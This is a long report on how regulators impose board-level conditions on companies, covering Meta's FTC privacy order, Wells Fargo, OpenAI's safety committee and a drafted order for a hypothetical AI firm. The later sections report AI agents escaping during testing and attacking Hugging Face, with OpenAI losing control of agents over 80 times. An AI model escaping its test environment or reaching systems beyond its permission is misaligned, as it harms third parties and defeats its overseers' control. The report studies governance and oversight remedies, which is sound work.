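The loss of the minority seats may also matter, because a commission drawn only from the president's party is less likely to publish criticism of its own decisions. The FTC typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Much of what the public knows about the weaknesses of the 2019 settlement comes from the two dissents.

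The ruling changes less in court, because the Justice Department, which filed the 2019 case against Facebook, already answered to the president, and judges keep their independence. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion gave Article III courts as an example of offices without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Because Facebook's privacy rules are also part of a court order, a friendly FTC could not release Meta from them completely without going to Judge Kelly. But a judge usually acts only when a party asks, and Kelly might never hear of a breach if neither the FTC nor the Justice Department complained. He could appoint a private lawyer to prosecute a criminal contempt if the government refused, but judges very rarely do that.

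The Facebook case has so far continued through several changes of government. The FTC issued the first order under President Obama, negotiated the second in Trump's first term and tried to strengthen it under Biden. In January 2025 the agency decided that it had the power to modify the second order. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, concurred, and Trump made him FTC chair ten days later. Trump's Justice Department was still defending that power in April 2026. This is good evidence that governments of both parties want to keep the power, but it doesn't show that the current administration would impose the terms proposed in 2023.

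State attorneys general are a better safeguard, since no president can dismiss them. They won the August 2026 settlement over harm to children. Two months later, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is five times what Facebook paid the federal government in the 2019 settlement. But the states cannot enforce the FTC's order, so they cannot protect Meta's privacy committee. They could enforce the board-level terms of a future settlement if they joined the case as plaintiffs and the judgment gave each of them the right to do so.

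## Judging whether the company behaved differently

A company can obey every board-level term in an order and still treat its users as it did before. Most of what companies publish about their reforms describes committees, budgets and staff, so anyone judging an order's effect has to look elsewhere for evidence of how the company behaved.

### What would count as evidence

| Evidence | Where to look | How it can mislead |
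|---|---|---|
| The company changed or stopped a product after committee review | Minutes recording what management proposed, compared with what it launched | Management may have dropped the plan for commercial reasons |
| Staff or the assessor found problems before outsiders did | Incident reports, compared with the dates of press reports and lawsuits | Outsiders never hear about some of the problems a company finds |
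| The company broke the rules less often | Violations, counted by the date of the conduct | Better detection raises the count |
| The company improved more than similar companies | The same measures at its competitors | Competitors may be under orders of their own |

A changed product is the most direct evidence that the company behaved differently. If management wanted to merge two services' data, the committee objected, and the company launched the product with the data kept separate, there would be little reason to doubt the committee's influence. But board minutes are normally private, so outsiders rarely see such a case.

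Counts of recorded violations can hide an improvement. Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and people notice 20% of them. If an order halves the violations and doubles the chance of noticing each one, the recorded number stays at 20 (50 × 0.4). The date of a fine can also mislead. In December 2024 Ireland's data-protection regulator fined Meta €251 million over a breach in 2018, before the privacy committee existed.

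Comparing the company with others helps to separate the order's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If recorded incidents fall from 30 a year to 18 at the company under the order, and from 30 to 22 at its competitors, the order might explain 4 of the 12 incidents by which the company's total fell. Good comparisons for Facebook are scarce, because Google and Twitter were also under FTC privacy orders, and a strict European privacy law took effect for all three in May 2018.

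Meetings and spending prove much less. The number of times a committee met doesn't show whether it stopped any bad products. Meta said in January 2025 that it had put more than $8 billion into privacy since 2019. That rules out total neglect, but some of the money may have paid for work the company would have done anyway, as Judge Lin suspected of Alphabet's $500 million. Counts of completed reviews are also weak evidence, because automation could increase the number of reviews without improving them. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of its product risk reviews, though Meta said that people would still handle new and complex issues.

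### Facebook's record since 2020

There seems to be no public account of the privacy committee changing, delaying or stopping a product. It may still have done so. Management might also drop a doubtful plan because it expects hard questions from the committee, and that decision would not appear even in the minutes. But without a public account of such effects, outsiders can't credit the committee with them.

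The best-known product that Facebook stopped in this period was its face recognition system. In November 2021 the company said it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, and it had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the same technology. The 2019 order's limits on face recognition may also have contributed. Because the shutdown had several possible causes, it is weak evidence that the committee changed the company's behavior.

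The main official evidence about the new privacy programme is the first independent assessment, which found gaps that the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public. The FTC's staff lawyers later accused Meta, in *Complaint Counsel's Reply to Legal Issues* (2024), of failing to set up an effective programme in the time the order allowed. Meta answered that it had complied with the order's rules for the programme, and complained that the FTC had acted just before reviewing the first full assessment.

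Meta's complaint about timing is partly fair, since the first assessment covered only six months of a new programme. But Facebook had accepted the order's deadline for having the programme in place. The later assessments, whose findings the public has not seen, would be much better evidence, especially if they showed how many of the original gaps remained after two years.

The two incidents that the FTC alleged in 2023 say little about the committee, because of when they happened:

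- Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, was supposed to let children talk only to people their parents had approved. Coding errors let some of them join group chats and video calls with other people. The FTC dated the problem from late 2017 to 2019. According to Meta, the agency already knew about the errors when the 2020 order took effect.
- Facebook had promised in 2018 to stop giving an app new data about anyone who had not used it for 90 days. Some apps kept receiving the data until the middle of 2020. Facebook disclosed the mistake that July and estimated that about 5,000 developers had received data they should not have.

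The app error began about two years before the order and continued into its first weeks. Meta reported both problems itself, which counts in its favour when judging who finds problems first. This does not show that the new programme led to the reports, because Meta disclosed the Messenger Kids problem before the programme existed.

Some later evidence is less favourable. In 2021 privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote that the company lacked adequate control over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise not to use a particular kind of data for a particular purpose. The news site Motherboard published their document in 2022, and Facebook replied that the document did not describe all of the company's processes and controls. The warning is still worrying, because management's assurances are of little use to a privacy committee if management cannot tell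 where the data goes.

Outsiders were also the first to expose a serious problem in 2025. Academic researchers in Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium reported that Meta's Android apps linked people's web browsing to their Facebook and Instagram accounts, even when they browsed in private mode. Meta had used the method since September 2024 and stopped on the day the researchers published. It said it was discussing a possible misunderstanding about Google's policies. Either the staff who carry out the order's privacy reviews allowed this method or nobody asked them to review it, and both would be worrying in the programme's fifth year.

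Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He said that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that he had warned executives this might break the 2020 order, and that Meta retaliated against him. Meta denied this and said he had left because of poor performance. If his account is right, Meta learned of the problem from its own staff but did not fix it.

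Facebook has clearly built a much larger privacy programme than it had before 2019, and it has reported some mistakes before outsiders found them. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the committee has made users' data safer.

### The $25 billion New Mexico judgment

The far larger sum in the New Mexico case does not by itself prove that the 2020 order failed. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive. Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty on 21 October.

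The jury counted violations by the likely audience for each statement:

- 11 statements in major news outlets × 2.1 million, roughly the state's population = 23.1 million
- 15 statements through Facebook's own channels × 1,386,648, an estimate of its users in the state = 20.8 million

At the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of the 43.9 million violations, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Mathew found the maximum justified but cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

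The penalty therefore depends heavily on how many people might have heard a statement, and does not measure how many people lost control of their data or how often Facebook broke a rule. By comparison, 46 states and two territories settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for $459 million in total. The facts behind the claims were much the same, so the difference comes mostly from the law, the method of counting and New Mexico's decision to go to trial.

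The case also covered more than privacy. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) lists five categories of statement, three of which concern misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its content rules equally. The 2020 order did not make the privacy committee responsible for those subjects.

The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) dates the 26 statements to between 2010 and 2021. The FTC order took effect on 27 April 2020, so most of that period came before it.

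| Part of the case | Date | Before or after the order took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's promise never to sell users' information | 2010 | Before |
| Checks on app developers that the state asked about | 2012–2018 | Before |
| Use of the harvested data for political advertising | 2016 election | Before |
| Promise to investigate apps and tell affected users | From March 2018 | Before, but Facebook could have kept the promise later |
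| Latest of the 26 statements | 2021 | After |

So at least one statement came after the order, but most of the period the jury considered came before it. The verdict's categories and the total penalty do not separate the two periods. Nine of the statements concerned the response to Cambridge Analytica. That category's total of just over 18.1 million violations is consistent with eight statements in news outlets and one through the company's own channels. Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, gave interviews about the scandal in spring 2018, two years before the order, so most of the nine probably date from then.

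Facebook's promise to notify users is the part of the case most relevant to later conduct. Mathew found that the company told users about misuse by only two apps out of thousands. Facebook made the promise before it had a privacy committee, but from 2020 onward the committee's members could have asked whether the company had kept it. There is no public sign of whether they did.

Sandberg's evidence concerns the period before the order. *Sandberg said 'I don't know' to 6 Facebook app-vetting gaps, video shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she told state lawyers she didn't know whether Facebook had verified app developers' identities, checked who owned the apps, or made developers explain how they would use people's data. She also sat on Facebook's board from 2012. The lawyers questioned her in August 2025, at least seven years after the events, so she may have forgotten the answers. Her testimony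 supports the case for an assessor who tells directors about such gaps, but it cannot show whether the present assessor does so.

Mathew also found that Facebook continued to make promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026) quotes him as writing that the wrongdoing "goes to the heart of Facebook's core business practices". This supports Chopra's argument that the trouble came from the business model, which the 2020 order mostly left alone. But the conduct covered by Mathew's finding largely came before that order.

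Meta's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and said that New Mexico had found only one other data breach in five years of looking, according to Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*. They also pointed out that the jury did not find that any New Mexican had seen the statements or been harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The point about harm may bear on whether the penalty is excessive. The point about old evidence does not excuse the older statements, but it is a good reason not to judge the committee by the verdict.

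Meta plans to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor that the state wants. A monitor could examine Facebook's current conduct, which the trial mostly did not cover.

### Wells Fargo's limit on growth

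The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gave Wells Fargo a much stronger reason to change. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the company's employees had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. On 2 February 2018 the Fed issued a consent order that barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

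The order tied the limit to reform of the board and the bank's controls:

1. Within 60 days, the bank had to submit plans for making the board a more effective overseer and for improving its management of compliance and operational risks.
2. The Fed had to accept the plans, and the bank had to adopt them and put them into practice.
3. An independent third party had to review the results.
4. Only then would the Fed consider lifting the limit.

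The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Fed lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, but left the order's other terms in force at the time.

If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, the limit left it with roughly $616 billion less in assets after seven years ($1.95 trillion × (1.04⁷ − 1)). At a 1% return on assets, that is about $6.2 billion in lost profit a year, more than 300 times the maximum FTC penalty for leaving Meta's privacy committee empty for a year. JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion during the limit, so directors and shareholders could easily see what the delay was costing.

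Even with new directors and a very expensive limit on growth, the bank's violations continued for several years. In March 2020 the Democratic staff of a House committee reported that the board had repeatedly let management send regulators inadequate plans. Two directors, including the chair, resigned days later. In December 2022 the federal consumer-finance regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mistreatment affecting more than 16 million accounts. Some of that conduct had continued after 2018.

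The eventual lifting of the limit is better evidence of change than a committee's attendance record, because the Fed and an outside reviewer had to be satisfied that the bank had carried out its plans. But it doesn't directly measure whether fewer customers were harmed, and the board terms were not the only cause of the change. Other regulators had their own orders in force, and in 2019 the bank hired a chief executive from outside, Charles Scharf, who replaced much of its senior management. Nobody can say how much the bank would have improved with only the new directors or only the limit.

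### Are the reforms cosmetic?

Sceptics argue that a company gives up little by offering a new committee, because the committee need not change what the company sells or how it makes money. Older research on shareholder suits gives them some support. Roberta Romano's *The Shareholder Suit* (1991) examined 139 suits, including class actions as well as derivative suits, against a sample of 535 listed companies from the late 1960s to 1987. Only about half of the settlements brought any money, and she judged most of the governance changes to be minor.

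Jessica Erickson's *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* (2010) examined about 180 derivative suits filed in federal courts in the year to June 2006. When suits against listed companies settled, they usually produced governance changes rather than substantial payments to the company. Erickson doubted that the usual changes did much good, because other research had found little link between features like extra independent directors and a company's performance.

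Stephen Ferris and colleagues, however, found in *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism* (2007) that the share of outside directors rose at companies involved in about 200 suits filed between 1982 and 1999. This shows that suits can change who sits on a board, but it is much weaker evidence of what those boards then did. By the same measure, a privacy committee with three independent members would count as a change before it had made any decisions.

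Research on criminal settlements has a similar gap. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but agree to drop them if the company keeps certain promises, which may include accepting an outside monitor. In *Too Big to Jail*, Brandon Garrett (2014) collected 255 of these and similar agreements made between 2001 and 2012, and found that about a quarter required a monitor. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 152 agreements and concluded that the Justice Department could not show whether they worked, because it had no measures of success.

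In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Because this is a share of settlements, it doesn't measure how well the earlier agreements worked. That would require knowing what share of all companies with an agreement offended again, and how many would have done so without one.

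Selection makes all these results hard to interpret, and it can push them in either direction:

- Regulators impose orders on companies with serious problems. Comparing those companies with ordinary ones makes orders look useless or even harmful.
- An order often follows an unusually bad year. A company that averages ten violations a year may get its order after a year with twenty, and would probably return to about ten whatever the order required.
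- A company that readily accepts reforms may already have decided to change, so the order gets credit for the company's own decision.
- Monitors' reports and committee minutes are usually confidential, while new scandals are public. Outsiders therefore see more of the failures than of the problems that somebody quietly prevented.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports one on outside auditors, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to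 report a plant falsely as meeting the pollution limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The sceptics seem right about reforms that only add directors or rename a committee, since nobody has shown that those changes reliably alter conduct. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason not to extend their view to every reform, because changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors changed what the plants did without replacing anyone who ran them. Facebook still pays the assessor that reviews it. The Gujarat result may not carry over fully to privacy programmes, because they can't be measured a second time with nearly the same result, as chimney smoke can.

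## Conditions that authorities have already placed on AI developers

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions on OpenAI's board without first proving that the company had broken any law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After both attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation.

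The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required before declaring that she had no objection to the recapitalization. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI includes many of the same requirements in more detail. Neither document is a consent order, because no court or agency issued either one.

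### The safety committee and its chair

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require safety measures and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Facebook's privacy committee has no comparable power over products. Because the committee and the business belong to different legal entities, the memorandum also requires a contract between them that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

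The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, along with any other safety information they get. He should therefore hear about a planned launch as early as the directors do. But he depends largely on what management chooses to report, since the conditions don't provide for an outside assessor.

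OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, so they cannot argue that a delay would cost investors too much. The rule helps less when directors disagree about what the mission requires. For example, a director who believes that OpenAI's models are safer than its competitors' could sincerely argue that a quick release benefits humanity.

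The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds this power through a special class of shares, although KPBS (2025) put its economic stake at about 26%. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through special shares, which protect his position as founder, while the foundation's shares protect a charity's mission.

The foundation's own board is the weak point, because neither document protects a committee member from removal by the other foundation directors, and the two boards can overlap almost completely. The conditions required only two foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

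### What the attorneys general are owed

| Event | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|
| A change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the foundation's appointment rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California | At least 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents |
| A material change to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
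| The contract that gives the committee its approval right, and material amendments to it | A prompt copy |
| Ordinary oversight | Meetings with foundation directors twice a year and with senior company managers every quarter |

Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The memorandum entitles California to notice of certain changes but gives it no veto over them. If the foundation planned to give up its appointment rights, the state would have three weeks to study the plan, with experts paid for by the foundation. To stop it, the state would then have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Oddly, the memorandum guarantees more warning of a headquarters move than of a cut in the safety committee's powers.

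The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The attorney general would first have to win an order from the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes about the memorandum, and only violating that order would be contempt. The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, whereas most of Alphabet's 2025 reforms are guaranteed for four years.

### The first year

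The conditions do not seem to have been publicly amended by early December 2026, but events that year tested them. In July, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the agents escaped during testing. But the committee's wider authority also covers development, so it could perhaps have required a more secure test environment.

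To do that, it would have needed to know that the existing one was inadequate, and even a committee with strong powers over management can do little about a danger that management has not noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

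Outsiders cannot easily see what role the committee plays. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that the committee has the final say on releases, but that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. In the autumn, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents this as the company's choice, and nobody has shown publicly that the committee required it.

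In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, became the second director to sit only on the foundation's board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible test, and outsiders could apply it to the committee more easily if OpenAI published the committee's decisions.

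*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. It also treats proper staffing of the committee as a duty under the memorandum, but no clause states that duty. The closest clause requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, and lets the foundation's board settle disagreements. The committee can therefore seek more help through the foundation's board, but most of that board's members also govern the company.

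### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its foundation under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. None of these remedies would by itself change the board, but because the foundation is a defendant, a settlement could strengthen its safety committee.

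The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), and the court's orders would matter much more than the money. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading statement about safety, as the New Mexico jury did with Facebook's statements.

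The suit also exposes a gap in the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised Bonta's office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations" but did not expressly promise incident reports or set a deadline for them. Bonta alleges that the company later refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports, and that every major AI lab faces the same challenge. Whoever is right, a clause listing the documents OpenAI had to provide after each incident would have left less room for dispute.

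Delaware's Department of Justice is also investigating OpenAI. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that the department had served the company with a subpoena a year after approving its restructuring.

### Why charity law gave the states leverage

Jennings and Bonta could bargain because OpenAI held charitable assets. As Delaware's attorney general, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. As California's attorney general, Bonta supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the nonprofit that holds them was incorporated elsewhere. In a letter quoted by MLex, they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

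The conversion was a good time for them to use that power, because a court challenge could have delayed the deal and unsettled investors. The foundation's 26% stake in the deal was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Some campaigners wanted Bonta to go much further. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argued that he could make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits, and a safety committee with a veto was a modest concession compared with that.

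Authorities have no such opening with an AI unit like Google DeepMind. Alphabet is an ordinary business, so the unit has no charitable beneficiaries for an attorney general to represent. Google did not need a charity regulator's consent when it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. An authority that wanted board-level terms would normally have to allege a violation, or wait until Alphabet needed official approval for something else, such as a merger.

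The structure would also be hard to copy. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the charitable foundation that controls the company, so the company's directors cannot disband it. A listed parent company has no controlling foundation, so its safety committee would belong to the board that answers to shareholders for the AI unit's profits, and that board could normally dissolve it.

### Orders about claims, products and models

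Other authorities have reached settlements with companies that sell or use AI, but usually over much narrower matters. These five orders and settlements were made or changed in 2025:

| Company and authority | What the case was about | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, FTC | Claims that its chatbot could do a lawyer's work | $193,000, notices to past subscribers, and evidence for such claims |
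| accessiBe, FTC | Claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million and evidence for such claims |
| Workado, FTC | Claims that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Evidence for accuracy claims and notices to customers |
| Earnest, Massachusetts | AI lending models that allegedly risked unfair treatment of some applicants | $2.5 million, plus testing and risk controls for its models |
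| Rytr, FTC | A tool that could write false product reviews | A ban on the review-writing service, until the FTC cancelled the order |

The first three settlements restrict marketing claims, Earnest's adds controls run by management, and Rytr's restricted a product. None of their announced terms changes who sits on a board or what directors decide. This is unsurprising, because a false claim about accuracy doesn't suggest a need for new directors.

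The DoNotPay and Rytr cases were two of five that the FTC announced in September 2024. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the other three involved deceptive business opportunities, a type of fraud that long predates generative AI.

The cases now pending against OpenAI have more potential to bind the company's leaders personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the suit, over harm to ChatGPT's users, as the first by a state against the company. A settlement that Altman signed could bind him personally, as Tesla's settlement bound Elon Musk. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency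 from OpenAI* (2026). Such a demand can lead to a case but imposes no new terms.

### The federal review of AI orders

A new federal order would also have to withstand the FTC's review of orders that burden AI, which the AI Action Plan requires. The review covers all the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and the Rytr decision was the first action under it, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

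The FTC had objected to Rytr's review feature because customers could use it to deceive shoppers. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the only two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, voted to cancel the consent order. They concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of the FTC Act and that the order did not benefit consumers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so neither party had a reason to defend the order.

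Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order as a rejection of cases that rely mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a tool. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. According to Wiggin and Dana, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

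A complaint like California's would probably fare better under this policy than the one against Rytr, because it alleges misleading statements about safety and an attack by the developer's own agents, and so doesn't depend on what a customer might do. A duty to give directors an assessor's findings would also be easier to defend as a light burden than a committee that can block releases, because it wouldn't delay any product.

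The policy is defensible because a rule about one generation of AI tools can become useless or harmful long before a 20-year order expires. Rytr also lost a feature even though its customers could ask any general-purpose chatbot to write the same fake reviews, and the ban affected people who wanted help writing honest ones.

The objection to the review is that it selects orders by technology. The FTC can already cancel an order that has no legal basis without an AI policy. When an order is lawful, the policy gives the company a way out of a promise it made to end a case, and other companies may sign settlements in the hope that a later government will release them. Waiting for evidence of harm is also a poor way to handle some AI risks. For example, the clearest evidence about OpenAI's test environment came after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

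Cancelling the Rytr order was defensible because the complaint relied heavily on possible misuse. The general instruction is harder to justify unless the FTC limits it to orders with a similar flaw. The Rytr case is also a weak guide to larger ones, since in 2026 the government was still defending its power to strengthen Meta's privacy order. Nor has the policy ended federal investigations of AI companies. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards.

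For now, the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a plan in September 2026 that included independent audits and stronger internal controls. Google and Meta were among them, so the plan, unlike the OpenAI conditions, covers AI units inside listed companies. A moral commitment carries no penalty of its own, but the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did in its first case against Facebook. A company that advertised these audits and then skipped them could therefore give the agency grounds for a binding order.

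## Drafting a board-level order for an AI unit: a worked example

Suppose a company called Larkfield, listed on Nasdaq, sells advertising and cloud computing. Its AI unit, Larkfield Labs, trains large models and runs them as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Larkfield's founder is its chief executive and chair. The founder owns only 9.8% of the shares, but each of those shares has ten votes instead of one, so the founder casts 52% of the votes.

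Larkfield told customers that its agents could not reach other organisations' computers during testing. An engineer found that they could and warned two executives in writing. The executives left the claim on the company's website, and nobody told the board. The FTC and a state attorney general have sued, and Larkfield has decided to settle.

The ten clauses below illustrate what the settlement might contain. No authority has proposed them, and a real order would be much longer.

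### The breach and the company

> *Illustrative clause 1: breach and enforcement.* The complaint alleges that Larkfield misled customers about the limits on its agents, and that executives kept the board from seeing a written warning. Larkfield neither admits nor denies these allegations. Every term below is part of the court's judgment. The FTC will also issue the same terms as its own order, and will not change that order without the judge's approval. The state may enforce every term. The founder signs as chief executive and as a shareholder.

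These allegations are based on the 2019 complaint against Facebook, which linked harm to users with failures by the company's leaders. A false statement to customers is deception, so the FTC would not have to prove that any AI model was unsafe. The withheld warning connects the violation to the board.

Clause 1 also avoids the dispute over Attachment A by specifying where the terms belong and who can change them. In exchange, the FTC gives up the power to add terms on its own. This is a real concession, although the FTC has been trying to use that power against Meta since 2023 and has not yet added a term. The state joins because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, and because a president cannot dismiss a state attorney general who wants to enforce the order.

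> *Illustrative clause 2: who must comply.* "Larkfield" means Larkfield, Inc., its successors and every business it controls. "The AI unit" means any group, under any name and in any country, that trains, tests or releases advanced models for Larkfield. Larkfield must give 30 days' notice before it transfers those models, or most of the unit's staff, to a business it does not control. The recipient must first agree to this order and set up its own committee.

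The definition of Larkfield adapts the one in the Facebook order that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved. That definition covers successors and any subsidiary, division or affiliate that Facebook "directly or indirectly controls". But the parts of the order on the privacy programme and the assessor use a shorter definition that names only Facebook, WhatsApp and their successors, so Meta could argue that those parts don't cover a new subsidiary. Meta also has up to 14 days after a change in its corporate structure to notify the FTC, which is too late for the FTC to influence the change. Clause 2 requires advance notice, which is closer to California's agreement with OpenAI.

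### What the committee decides

> *Illustrative clause 3: decisions that need review.* The committee must review each of these in advance:
>
> - the first release of a new model, including release to staff elsewhere in Larkfield;
> - the first test in which a model can reach computers outside Larkfield;
> - a change that gives a model new tools or permissions, or removes a safeguard;
> - an update that scores at least 10 points higher than the last version the committee reviewed on any dangerous-ability test listed in the annex.
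>
> The committee must also review every released model at least once every six months. Urgent security fixes can go ahead immediately, but the committee must review them within seven days.

The Facebook order also names types of change that need closer review, including completely new products, products for minors and products that use health or biometric data. Tesla's revised settlement showed that a list is useful, because people can argue over what counts as "material". Larkfield's list starts before release because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

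The 10-point threshold is arbitrary. Ten points could matter little on one test and a lot on another, so a real annex would set a separate threshold for each test.

> *Illustrative clause 4: the committee.* The committee has at least three directors and deals only with AI safety. No member may have worked for Larkfield or the founder, or run a business that gets more than 1% of its revenue from Larkfield. At least one member must have tested advanced AI models for safety, and another must have run security for a large computer network. The nominating committee proposes members, and the FTC or the state may reject anyone who does not meet these requirements. Members serve for three years, and each year the board must renominate them and the founder must vote for them. If anyone proposes removing a member, the founder must cast votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders. Anyone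 who acquires the founder's high-vote shares takes on these voting duties.

The ban on former employees comes from the Microsoft judgment, and the authorities' right to reject a candidate is adapted from the SEC's power over Tesla's securities lawyer. The founder's promises are new and address the biggest gap in Facebook's removal rule, which does not protect a member who fails to win re-election.

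The 1% limit is stricter than Nasdaq's usual test, which rules out an executive of a supplier that gets more than 5% of its revenue from the company. Hock Tan would have failed Larkfield's test, but he could pass Nasdaq's while serving on Meta's privacy committee because his company, Broadcom, got less than 4% of its revenue from Meta.

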